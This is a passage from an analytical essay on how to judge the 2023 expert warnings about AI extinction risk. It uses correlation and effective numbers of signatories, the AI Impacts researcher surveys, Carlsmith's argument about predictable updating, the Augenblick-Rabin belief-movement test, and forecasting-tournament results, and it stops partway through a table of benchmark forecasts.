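The 350 signatories count as about 3 independent people if the correlation r is 0.3, and as about 19 if it is 0.05. The effective number can't exceed 1/r however long the list grows, so another thousand signatures would hardly have changed either figure. Clemen and Winkler called such limits remarkably low in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

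Researchers can measure r when they know the right answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did so for nine AI models that act as judges in evaluations. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the first five judges supplied 90% of that. Nobody can do this for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody knows yet which forecasts are wrong, so we have to estimate r from what we know about how people formed their opinions.

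One way to choose r is to estimate how often people copied a leader. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), if leader and followers are equally reliable, r is the square of the probability that each follower copies. An r of 0.3 means that each signatory had a 55% chance of copying a leader such as Hinton, while 0.05 means a 22% chance. Both seem possible for 2023. Shared training and reading also make people more likely to make the same errors, even when nobody copies, so r could be higher than copying alone would suggest.

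The effective number is only a summary, and groups with the same r can differ a lot. Take 350 people who each have a 70% chance of being right on their own, and consider three cases that all correspond to r = 0.3:

- If each of them has a 55% chance of copying the same leader, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than the leader.
- If there is a 30% chance that they all copy one signal and a 70% chance that nobody copies, the majority is right 91% of the time.
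- Three fully independent people, which is what the formula says the group is worth, have a correct majority 78% of the time.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* acknowledges that the effective number given by its formula measures how steady the group's average is, but doesn't determine how often the group's majority is right.

Unanimity is especially misleading when advisers tend to make the same mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 in the simulation's underlying variables, all 14 were wrong on about one in 2,000.

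To turn an effective number into a credence, we also need to know how much evidence each signature provides. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that a group of interchangeable experts can supply at most 1/r times as much evidence as one of them, measured in log-odds. The next table applies this to someone who started with a credence of 2%, using three guesses at how many times more likely a person was to sign if the danger was real than if it was not.

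| Likelihood ratio of one signature | Credence if r = 0.3 | Credence if r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 98% |
| 2.3 | 25% | over 99.9% |

I'd be suspicious of anyone who picked a cell in this table and called it the answer.

Both inputs are guesses, and different guesses can produce almost any credence. The bottom right-hand cell is also an absurd reading of 2023, because it would mean that a one-sentence statement settled a question its signatories thought was open.

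The table leaves out everyone who didn't sign. Getting 350 signatures would be impressive if the organisers had approached 400 people, but might even count against the warning if they had approached 10,000. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, did not sign and publicly dismissed the talk of extinction. Surveys of a whole field avoid some of this problem because they also record the people who aren't worried.

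A modest rise in credence doesn't need many independent opinions, however. The civil servant who began at 4% and settled on 10% needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Two independent opinions with ratios of 1.7 each would supply it, as would ten with ratios of 1.1. Showing that much of the list was copying would refute someone who went to 90% because of it, but the civil servant could concede nearly all of the copying and stay at 10%.

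### What the signatories had seen

The number of signatories is weak evidence, so it makes more sense to ask what particular signatories knew, what changed their minds and what they stood to gain.

Hinton gave his reasons in several interviews when he left Google. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. For decades he had assumed that making neural networks more like the brain would make them better. He now suspected that their way of learning was already better than the brain's, because a model with far fewer connections than a brain stored far more knowledge than any one person. Many copies of a model can also learn different things and share them at once, which people can't do. These are a specialist's observations about systems he knew well, and he could make them without relying on anyone else's alarm.

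Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that July that systems such as ChatGPT had surprised him and others. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He too was reacting to the technology, but not wholly independently of Hinton. The two had been colleagues for decades and were looking at the same few products, so anything misleading about those products could have misled both.

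The heads of the AI companies had the best access, including to models the public had not seen, but most of them had not changed their minds in 2023. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had read on the subject. His signature therefore can't have been a product of the 2023 surge, but we also can't learn much from it about the evidence of 2023. His view also came partly from Bostrom, whom many other signatories had read.

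The signatories' incentives also differed. Critics had already pointed out what the executives stood to gain, so a sceptic can explain their signatures without assuming they knew of any danger. Hinton's signature is harder to explain this way. He had stayed off the March letter because he did not want to criticise Google while he worked there. At 75, he had less to lose by leaving than a younger researcher would, but he gained little by casting doubt on his life's work. Bengio also gained little by casting doubt on his, although both men became much more famous. Other signatories, such as the US congressman Ted Lieu, had no research of their own to report, so their signatures mainly show whom they found convincing.

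Hinton and Bengio had seen first-hand how capable the systems were. But in 2023 there was little direct evidence about whether a highly capable system might escape human control and do catastrophic harm. The claim that it might rested mostly on arguments that a small number of writers had developed years earlier, such as the argument that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire power. Hinton and Bengio both judged these arguments for themselves. But a hundred people who find the same argument persuasive will all be wrong if it has a flaw that none of them noticed.

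Agreement about AI capabilities can raise a person's credence in catastrophe only so far. Suppose a woman is 50% sure that AI will surpass people this century, and thinks that if it does, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Her credence in a catastrophe of this kind is 5%. If Hinton, Bengio and everyone else with first-hand knowledge convince her that AI will certainly surpass people, it rises to 10%. More testimony about capabilities can't raise it further, because the remaining uncertainty is about whether AI that surpasses people would cause a catastrophe.

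### When a follower's agreement adds something

Philosophers have argued over whether a follower's agreement is ever evidence. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), imagined a guru whose disciples believe whatever he tells them. Once we know what the guru thinks, a disciple's agreement is no further evidence, because she would have agreed whether he was right or wrong. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. In the cascade model, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, like Cleo's. For agreement to count as further evidence, Goldman required only that a person be somewhat more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong, which falls short of complete independence.

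David Coady objected in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that people choose whom to follow, and that choosing well takes skill. If twenty engineers who know the field all defer to the same colleague, that is evidence about the colleague, even if none of them has checked the particular claim. An onlooker who can't judge Hinton's competence learns something about it when she finds out that other researchers trust him. But if she already knows that he is one of the most respected people in his field, finding out that another researcher trusts him gives her almost no further evidence.

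Jennifer Lackey argued in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people can depend on a source and still think for themselves. A follower may monitor how reliable her source is and would speak up if she noticed something wrong. Suppose a researcher reading Bengio's argument for how AI might go rogue has a 40% chance of spotting the flaw and refusing to sign if the argument is bad, and a 5% chance of refusing by mistake if it is good. Her signature then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, in favor of the argument being good, although she contributed no evidence of her own.

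Goldman's test gives the same answer, since this researcher is more likely to agree when the argument is good. He and Lackey therefore disagree more about how often people copy blindly than about how much blind copying is worth. For 2023, the weight of each signature depends on how the signatory came to agree. Someone who spent a week looking for holes in the argument adds some support, while someone who signed without checking it because Hinton had signed adds none. The published list didn't show which signatories had checked. Checkers can also share a blind spot, so a second reader who would catch only the flaws that the first had already looked for adds less than 1.6.

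### Consensus that indicates knowledge

A group might agree because its members know something, because they share an interest, or by luck. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), Boaz Miller proposed three conditions under which knowledge becomes the best explanation. The members should mean the same thing by the claim and apply the same standards of evidence to it. Their evidence should come from several methods that seem to support the same conclusion. And they should be socially diverse, so that no single interest or prejudice could easily account for their agreement.

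The consensus that smoking causes cancer carries a lot of weight. Researchers in many countries, with different funders and politics, reached it through population studies, animal experiments and chemical analysis of smoke, and they agree closely on what the claim means.

The May statement is weakest on shared meaning, because it was a recommendation that gave no probability, date or mechanism. A person who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it alongside someone who feared that AI itself would take over. The evidence in 2023 was also rather narrow, mostly rapid progress in capabilities and general arguments about what capable systems would do. The list of signatories looks better on diversity. It included academics and executives, and researchers from China as well as North America and Europe, though many signatories came from one profession and had read the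 same books.

Miller's conditions apply to groups that agree, and AI researchers did not, as LeCun's refusal showed. A claim that fails the conditions can still be true, since the first people to notice a danger will rarely have several methods and a diverse consensus behind them. Someone without first-hand knowledge could reasonably have treated the statement as a sign that well-informed people took the risk seriously, and raised a low credence by a few points, but the number of signatories could not have justified believing that catastrophe was likely.

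## Checking whether beliefs moved in step with the evidence

A signature on the May 2023 statement showed what a person would endorse that month but not what she had believed a year earlier, so we can't use the list to measure how far the surge changed anyone's mind. For that we need credences from before and after the surge, given in answer to the same question. The public polls never collected credences, but one series of surveys of AI researchers did.

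### What researchers answered before and after the surge

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The last two surveys happened to fall on either side of the surge. The 2022 survey came a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey ran in October, after both open letters and just before the Bletchley summit.

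*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people took the 2023 survey, 15% of those reached. Bengio was one of them. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, so fewer people answered each one. "Human-level AI" in the table means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

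| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| Probability that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | median 5%, mean 14% (559 people) | median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 people) |
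| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2060 | 2047 |

The extinction answers hardly changed. The average change in the first two rows, weighted by precision, is about zero, give or take three percentage points. That margin allows for a small rise but not a doubling. Because many people answer in round numbers, a median can stay at 5% while opinions shift, but the spread didn't change either. The middle half of the answers to the first question covered 19 points in both years. On the third question concern fell, and the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance went from 48% to 38%. The 2016 survey had also found a median of 5%.

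Expected dates did move. The year with a 50% chance of human-level AI had shifted by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then came 13 years closer in a little over a year. (That brought it back to where experts had once put it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median date was somewhere between 2040 and 2050.)

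The two results are compatible, because the extinction questions in the table set no deadline. A researcher who thinks human-level AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, regardless of when it arrives, can come to expect it sooner without changing that estimate. But a researcher who thinks an earlier arrival leaves less time to make AI safe should have raised her estimate, and respondents as a group don't seem to have reasoned that way.

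The 13-year shift is less reliable than it looks. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event as machines doing every task, but the forecast was 2116, about 70 years later. For the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, dates moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 moved later. GPT-4 gave researchers their most direct evidence about specific tasks, yet the vaguest forecasts moved most, so some of the larger shift may reflect mood rather than evidence.

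Worried people may be overrepresented among the respondents because they answered more often than others, but they didn't produce the median extinction estimate of 5%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. AI Impacts also found the same median among respondents who had discussed the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most.

Wording is a bigger problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey of the public in which people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median estimate of 5%. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of unlikely events, the estimate was about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so wording may affect them less. Still, as with the public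 polls, the change between 2022 and 2023, or the lack of one, is safer to rely on than the level.

### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as coming soon. Surveys of other groups often give far higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the first row of the table. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, three quarters of whom gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Most of the difference probably comes from who chose to take part, so putting these figures in date order would probably give the false impression that concern rose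 sharply after 2023.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. A survey taken once can't distinguish these explanations, so it can't settle whether the unconcerned experts are missing something.

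Surveys show some sign of a change in what researchers want done. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions and samples differ, so the gap doesn't measure a trend. A researcher can also come to favour a slowdown without thinking extinction more likely.

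### New beliefs or old ones made public

Public warnings multiplied while the credences people reported anonymously stayed flat, which fits the possibility that opinions long held in private had become safe to voice. Kuran calls hiding such opinions "preference falsification", and he used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise even the revolutionaries.

Suppose ten researchers all privately have a credence of 10%, and one of them says so openly. Each of the other nine will speak only after a certain number of people have, with one waiting for two people, another for three, and so on up to ten. Nobody joins the first speaker. Then Hinton speaks, which makes two, so the researcher waiting for two speaks, then the one waiting for three, until all ten have spoken. An observer sees the number of openly worried researchers in the group rise from one to ten, although no credence has changed.

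The 2022 survey suggests that many AI researchers had concerns they had not yet voiced. Nearly half of its respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance if human-level AI is ever built, at a time when few researchers said such things in public. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic made national news by putting the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026), though a figure of that size was not new among AI researchers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, by contrast, described a change of mind. He said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

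But we can't infer from the flat survey results whether the people who signed the letters changed their beliefs. Even if all 350 signatories of the May statement had been among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts wrote to, and each had raised her credence by 20 percentage points, the average would have risen by only 0.35 points. The survey does show that the wider field's predicted dates moved in the same direction as Hinton's and Bengio's.

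Some researchers may also have exaggerated their concern to fit in, which would leave anonymous credences just as flat. What separates exaggeration from candour is the gap between anonymous and public answers:

| What happened in 2023 | Anonymous credences | Credences stated publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers changed their minds | rise | rise |
| Researchers revealed what they already thought | stay flat | rise to the anonymous level |
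| Researchers exaggerated to fit in | stay flat | rise above the anonymous level |

The cleanest way to measure this gap is to randomly assign researchers to answer either anonymously or under their own names. Repeating the experiment every year would show whether the gap closes or reverses. It is too late to run it for 2022, but emails and private messages from that time, or surveys that return to the same people, could partly replace it. AI Impacts draws a fresh sample for each survey, so its average could stay flat even if many researchers became more worried and as many became less so.

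The data are better explained by researchers speaking more openly about beliefs they already held than by researchers changing their minds, at least for the field as a whole and for extinction risk. If so, they overreacted to the news of 2023 less than it seemed, because their beliefs changed less than it seemed. This doesn't show whether their credences were sensible in 2022.

### The rule about expected credence

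For people whose credences did change, probability theory provides a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A rational person's credence today equals the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold each one.

Suppose that at the start of 2023 the civil servant has a credence of 4% and is waiting for the next big AI model. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it will astonish her, in which case she would go to 12%. Otherwise she would drop to 2%. The average is 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2%, which is 4%, so her credences are consistent. If she would instead stay at 4% after an unimpressive model, the average is 5.6%, which should already be her credence. She would be planning to raise her credence if the model astonishes her without planning to lower it otherwise.

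The rule limits the chance anyone can give to becoming much more worried. The civil servant can't think it more than 50% likely that her credence will double, because even if it fell to zero in every other case, her average future credence would be higher than her present one. For the same reason, she can't give more than a 10% chance to a tenfold rise. In general, the chance she gives to ever reaching x times her present credence can be at most 1/x.

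She actually went from 4% to 10%, a factor of 2.5. A rational person at 4% could have considered that rise up to 40% likely, so there is nothing suspicious about it. Someone who went from 0.1% to 10% has more to explain, because before the surge they should have been at least 99% sure that they would never reach 10%.

### Alarm that people could have seen coming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI in the middle of the surge, in his May 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk". He had noticed that when a new model comes out, many people who try it become much more worried about AI. This makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But many of them already knew that AI was improving quickly, and Carlsmith thought they should have been worried in advance.

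He accepted that a rational person can sometimes predict which way her credence will move. In his example, someone is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, her credence in an AI catastrophe will be 50%, and if not, 10%. Her credence now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. She can be 80% sure that it will rise by 8 points, but the 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points balances this, so the expected change is zero.

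The mistake he had in mind looks different. Someone says 10% when asked about catastrophe. Pressed for detail, she says 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, which comes to 18%. Then the model arrives, it is as good as she expected, and she finds herself at 50%. Carlsmith shows the cost with a bet. Beforehand, she agrees that if GPT-6 turns out scary smart she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe. At 20% the ticket would be worth $20 to her, so this seems a good deal. Once the model is out she values the ticket at $50 and has to sell it for $30. (Collecting on such a ticket would be difficult, but the loss by her own lights is real enough.)

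Carlsmith thought he had got this wrong himself. In a 2021 report, he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. These estimates implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems were built. He realised that if they actually existed, he would be far more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant, and he soon raised the 5% to more than 10%.

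His argument also applies to people who waited for experts to speak up. Someone who put the risk at 1%, but would raise it to 10% if leading researchers warned of extinction, must have thought such a warning no more than 10% likely. She may have thought so. But if she found the May statement unsurprising and still became ten times more worried because of it, her earlier estimate had left out evidence she expected to see.

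Some foreseeable rises in credence are reasonable. Carlsmith borrowed an example from Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. She is therefore 80% confident that she will see no sign and that her credence in dying will rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and its dangers are modest should expect to grow slightly more worried as it gets closer. But the woman would not be justified in jumping to 50% when she sees no sign, unless she had also learned something about the size of the waterfall.

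When people do jump like that, Carlsmith suspects that the earlier figure was too low, because distant dangers feel unreal and people discount them. The rule doesn't imply this. He mentions people with a fear of flying, whose estimate of the chance of a crash shoots up once they are on the plane. They can predict the rise, but they would be foolish to adopt the higher figure a week before the flight. The question is whether people playing with GPT-4 were more like the nervous flyer or more like a soldier who learns at the front what war is. Carlsmith leans towards the soldier, since somebody looking at a real system has more information than somebody imagining one. I think that is right about what AI can do, but less clearly right about whether it will escape human control, because a session with a chatbot reveals little about that.

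He also warned against keeping an old figure for the sake of consistency. If 0.1% was simply a bad estimate, one should drop it.

### Movement and uncertainty

Few people in 2022 wrote down what they would believe if a model like GPT-4 appeared. But *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) introduces a test that needs only the credences people reported over time. The test works even if nobody ever learns the outcome, which makes it attractive for a question like human extinction.

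The test compares the movement in a person's credence with the fall in her uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is her credence, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing her mind should therefore be learning a lot and should, on average, end up more certain.

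For example, a person about to watch two fair coin tosses has a 25% credence that both will land heads, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, her credence drops to zero and her movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, her credence rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 0.1875, the same as her initial uncertainty.

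The equality follows from the rule about expected credence. If a credence changes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). The value of 2p − 1 is fixed before the news arrives, and the rule implies that p − q averages zero, so the product also averages zero. Under this formula, any change towards 50% counts as excess movement, and any change away from 50% counts as a deficit.

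Suppose someone's credence in catastrophe went from 5% to 15% in the spring of 2023, then down to 8% by the end of the year. Her movement is 0.10² + 0.07², or 0.0149. She ended the year less sure than she began it, as her uncertainty rose by 0.0261, from 0.0475 to 0.0736. Her excess movement is her movement plus this rise, or 0.0410.

A perfectly rational person can raise her estimate of the risk from 5% to 15% and then lower it to 8% without having overreacted. Suppose that at 5% she had a 25% chance of getting news that would raise her estimate to 15%, and that otherwise it would have drifted down to 1.7%. Once at 15%, she had an 80% chance of reassuring news that would lower it to 8% and a 20% chance of alarming news that would raise it to 43%.

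| Path | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 15% → 8% | 20% | 0.0149 | −0.0261 | 0.0410 |
| 5% → 15% → 43% | 5% | 0.0884 | −0.1976 | 0.2860 |
| 5% → 1.7%, then no change | 75% | 0.0011 | 0.0311 | −0.0300 |
| Average | | 0.0082 | 0.0082 | 0 |

She had a 20% chance of following this path, and only the average over all three paths has to balance. For the same reason, testing only the people who became alarmed would be unfair. They all moved towards 50%, so they all show excess movement, while the people whose estimates drifted down to 1.7% got no news coverage.

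One path would have to be extreme to count against somebody by itself. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person who starts at 5% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 0.95. It would take 48 swings from 5% to 15% and back to exceed that. They admit this kind of bound is very conservative, and they prefer to pool many paths. As a rule of thumb, they want a total movement of at least 3 before trusting the pooled result, which would take about 200 paths like hers.

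Those 200 paths can't all come from one question in one year. If 200 people go from 5% to 15% because they saw the same demonstration of GPT-4, their paths are closer to one observation than to 200, much like the beliefs of followers in a cascade. A proper test needs many questions whose answers don't depend on the same few events.

With that kind of data, the test can detect real faults. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters answering nearly 300 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2014, and found that beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. In a large sports betting market, price movement roughly matched the fall in uncertainty once they had removed some very rapid changes. Whether people overreact or underreact also seems to depend on the strength of the evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from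 Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in experiments and market data that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If that holds for AI, the same reader in 2023 could have overreacted to a strange chatbot conversation and underreacted to a large, well-documented jump in capabilities.

### Looking for a long enough series

Forecasting websites seem a natural source for such data, since they record how predictions change from day to day. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that Metaculus, one of the best known, opened a question in August 2022 on when somebody would announce the first general AI system. The question was open for the whole surge, but forecasters had to predict a date, and the simple form of the test works only for yes-or-no questions.

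Augenblick and Rabin show why dates are harder to check than credences. A credence must stay between 0% and 100%, so we know what counts as a big change. An expected date has no such limits, and it can rationally move by any amount if the forecaster was unsure enough at the start. For dates, the expected squared movement has to equal the expected fall in the variance, a measure of how widely the forecaster spreads her guesses. The 13-year shift in the AI Impacts surveys is a squared movement of 169 squared years. For a single person whose guesses had a standard deviation of 30 years, that would match the fall in variance if the standard deviation then fell to 27. Anyone testing the Metaculus series would need the spread of the forecasts at every step, and would have to allow for newcomers joining during 2023, since a change in membership can change a group's forecast.

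The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began a more suitable project in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track the probabilities experts and members of the public give to developments in AI. But most waves ask new questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presented the panel's first update to a question from its first wave, about a year after the original answers. Two answers per person show only one change, and the panel started too late to cover the 2023 surge.

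So we can't use any of these series to judge whether people updated well on extinction during 2023. It would be more practical to pool hundreds of short-term yes-or-no questions about AI, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by June. Excess movement in those forecasts would show that forecasters tend to overreact to AI news, which would be indirect evidence about how they treated the question of extinction.

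### What failing or passing would mean

If a large set of credences about AI failed the test by moving too much, we would know that something had gone wrong in how people formed them, but not whether the surge overshot the evidence. Suppose two women each went from 2% to 10% in 2023. The first had known the arguments for years but ignored them until GPT-4 caught her attention, and her evidence had supported 10% all along. The second panicked at the headlines, and her evidence supported 2% throughout. Both have an excess movement of 0.0768, so a thousand people like the first would fail the test as badly as a thousand like the second, even though the first group's credences were too low in 2022 and the second group's were too high in 2023. To tell the groups apart, we would need a separate estimate of what the evidence supported.

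Augenblick and Rabin make a related point about people who respond perfectly to new evidence but start with the wrong credence. Their credences tend to drift towards the figure they should have started with. If that figure is closer to 50% than their starting credence, they show excess movement even though each update is sensible.

Passing the test doesn't prove good judgement either. Someone who ignores a piece of evidence has the same credences as someone who never received it, so the test can't distinguish them. A researcher who said 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023 would pass, because neither her credence nor her uncertainty changed. She might have weighed everything that happened in those seven years and found that it balanced out, or she might have given the same answer each time without thinking.

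## Scoring the forecasts and warnings of 2023

Comparing forecasts with what later happened can show more than tracking how the forecasts changed. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be checked this way yet, but people also forecast what AI would do within a few years, and many of those questions had answers by December 2026.

### Squared error and calibration

Forecasting tournaments usually use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome over many questions. It rewards honesty. Someone who thinks an event is 20% likely expects a score of 0.16 if she says so, and a worse 0.20 if she says 0% to sound decisive.

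Suppose four people forecast in 2022 whether AI will pass each of ten tests by 2025, and it passes four of them.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10% for every test | 0.33 |
| 50% for every test | 0.25 |
| 40% for every test | 0.24 |
| 70% for the four tests AI passed, 20% for the other six | 0.06 |

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, events given 40% about four times in ten, and so on. The first forecaster is badly calibrated, since her 10% events happened four times in ten. The third is perfectly calibrated but can't tell easy tests from hard ones. The last has the best score by far because she knew which tests were easy for AI, although her calibration is imperfect (her 70% events always happened). With only ten questions, much of this could be luck.

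The score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. If AI doesn't wipe out humanity by 2100, a person who gave it a 3% chance will have a squared error of 0.0009, and someone who gave it 0.4% will have 0.00002.

### From a warning to a checkable claim

Tournament organisers word their questions carefully, but *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cautions that such questions don't represent how messy real situations are. Most of what people said about AI in 2023 was imprecise. The pause letter asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, which is a question rather than a prediction that could be scored. TheLLM-era warning "AI could disrupt elections" can't be proved false, because "could" allows for the disruption never happening. Sceptics were no more precise. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, called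 fears about generative AI and misinformation "overblown", a word that doesn't specify how much misinformation would prove them wrong.

A checkable warning needs a threshold, a date, an observable event and somebody to decide whether the event has happened. "AI could help terrorists make a virus" might become "by the end of 2026, a randomised trial will show that novices with AI complete the laboratory steps significantly more often than novices with only the internet". The new wording should be something the speaker would have accepted at the time, since otherwise she may object that she never said it. If she gave no probability, we can't calculate a Brier score and can say only whether the claim has held up.

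A forecast's score can depend on the detailed rules for resolving the question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave this a 40% chance by 2030 but only 2% by 2027. He had noticed that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after a solution appears. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Under the rules, the proof can't count before late 2028. Mayland's 2% forecast will therefore get a nearly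 perfect score for 2027, even though the event most readers would have had in mind has already happened.

### The tournament that closed before ChatGPT

The best set of scoreable forecasts from this period comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They answered questions in four stages, working in teams, explaining their reasons and revising their figures, and the institute paid prizes for persuasive arguments. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the 2023 surge can't have influenced the forecasts.

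Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

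The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Humanity's survival to 2030 will not show which group was right, because the superforecasters gave it a 99.9999% chance and the experts 99.98%. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would split an extra $10,000 for preventing existential risks.

For questions that will resolve after 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants earn more if they correctly predict what the others will say. Those who predicted the others best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. They may have had better judgement, but reciprocal scoring rewards knowing the crowd's opinion, which may carry little information in a cascade. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's answers, and that they are a small social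 group who had often discussed forecasts together.

The experts weren't a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement long concerned with AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

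Four months of argument hardly changed participants' views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought because decades would pass before a result could embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Some participants blamed the format, complaining of large anonymous teams and replies that took a week to arrive.

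### Who was closer on AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI benchmarks and competitions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists how probable each group had considered the result that AI achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
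| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

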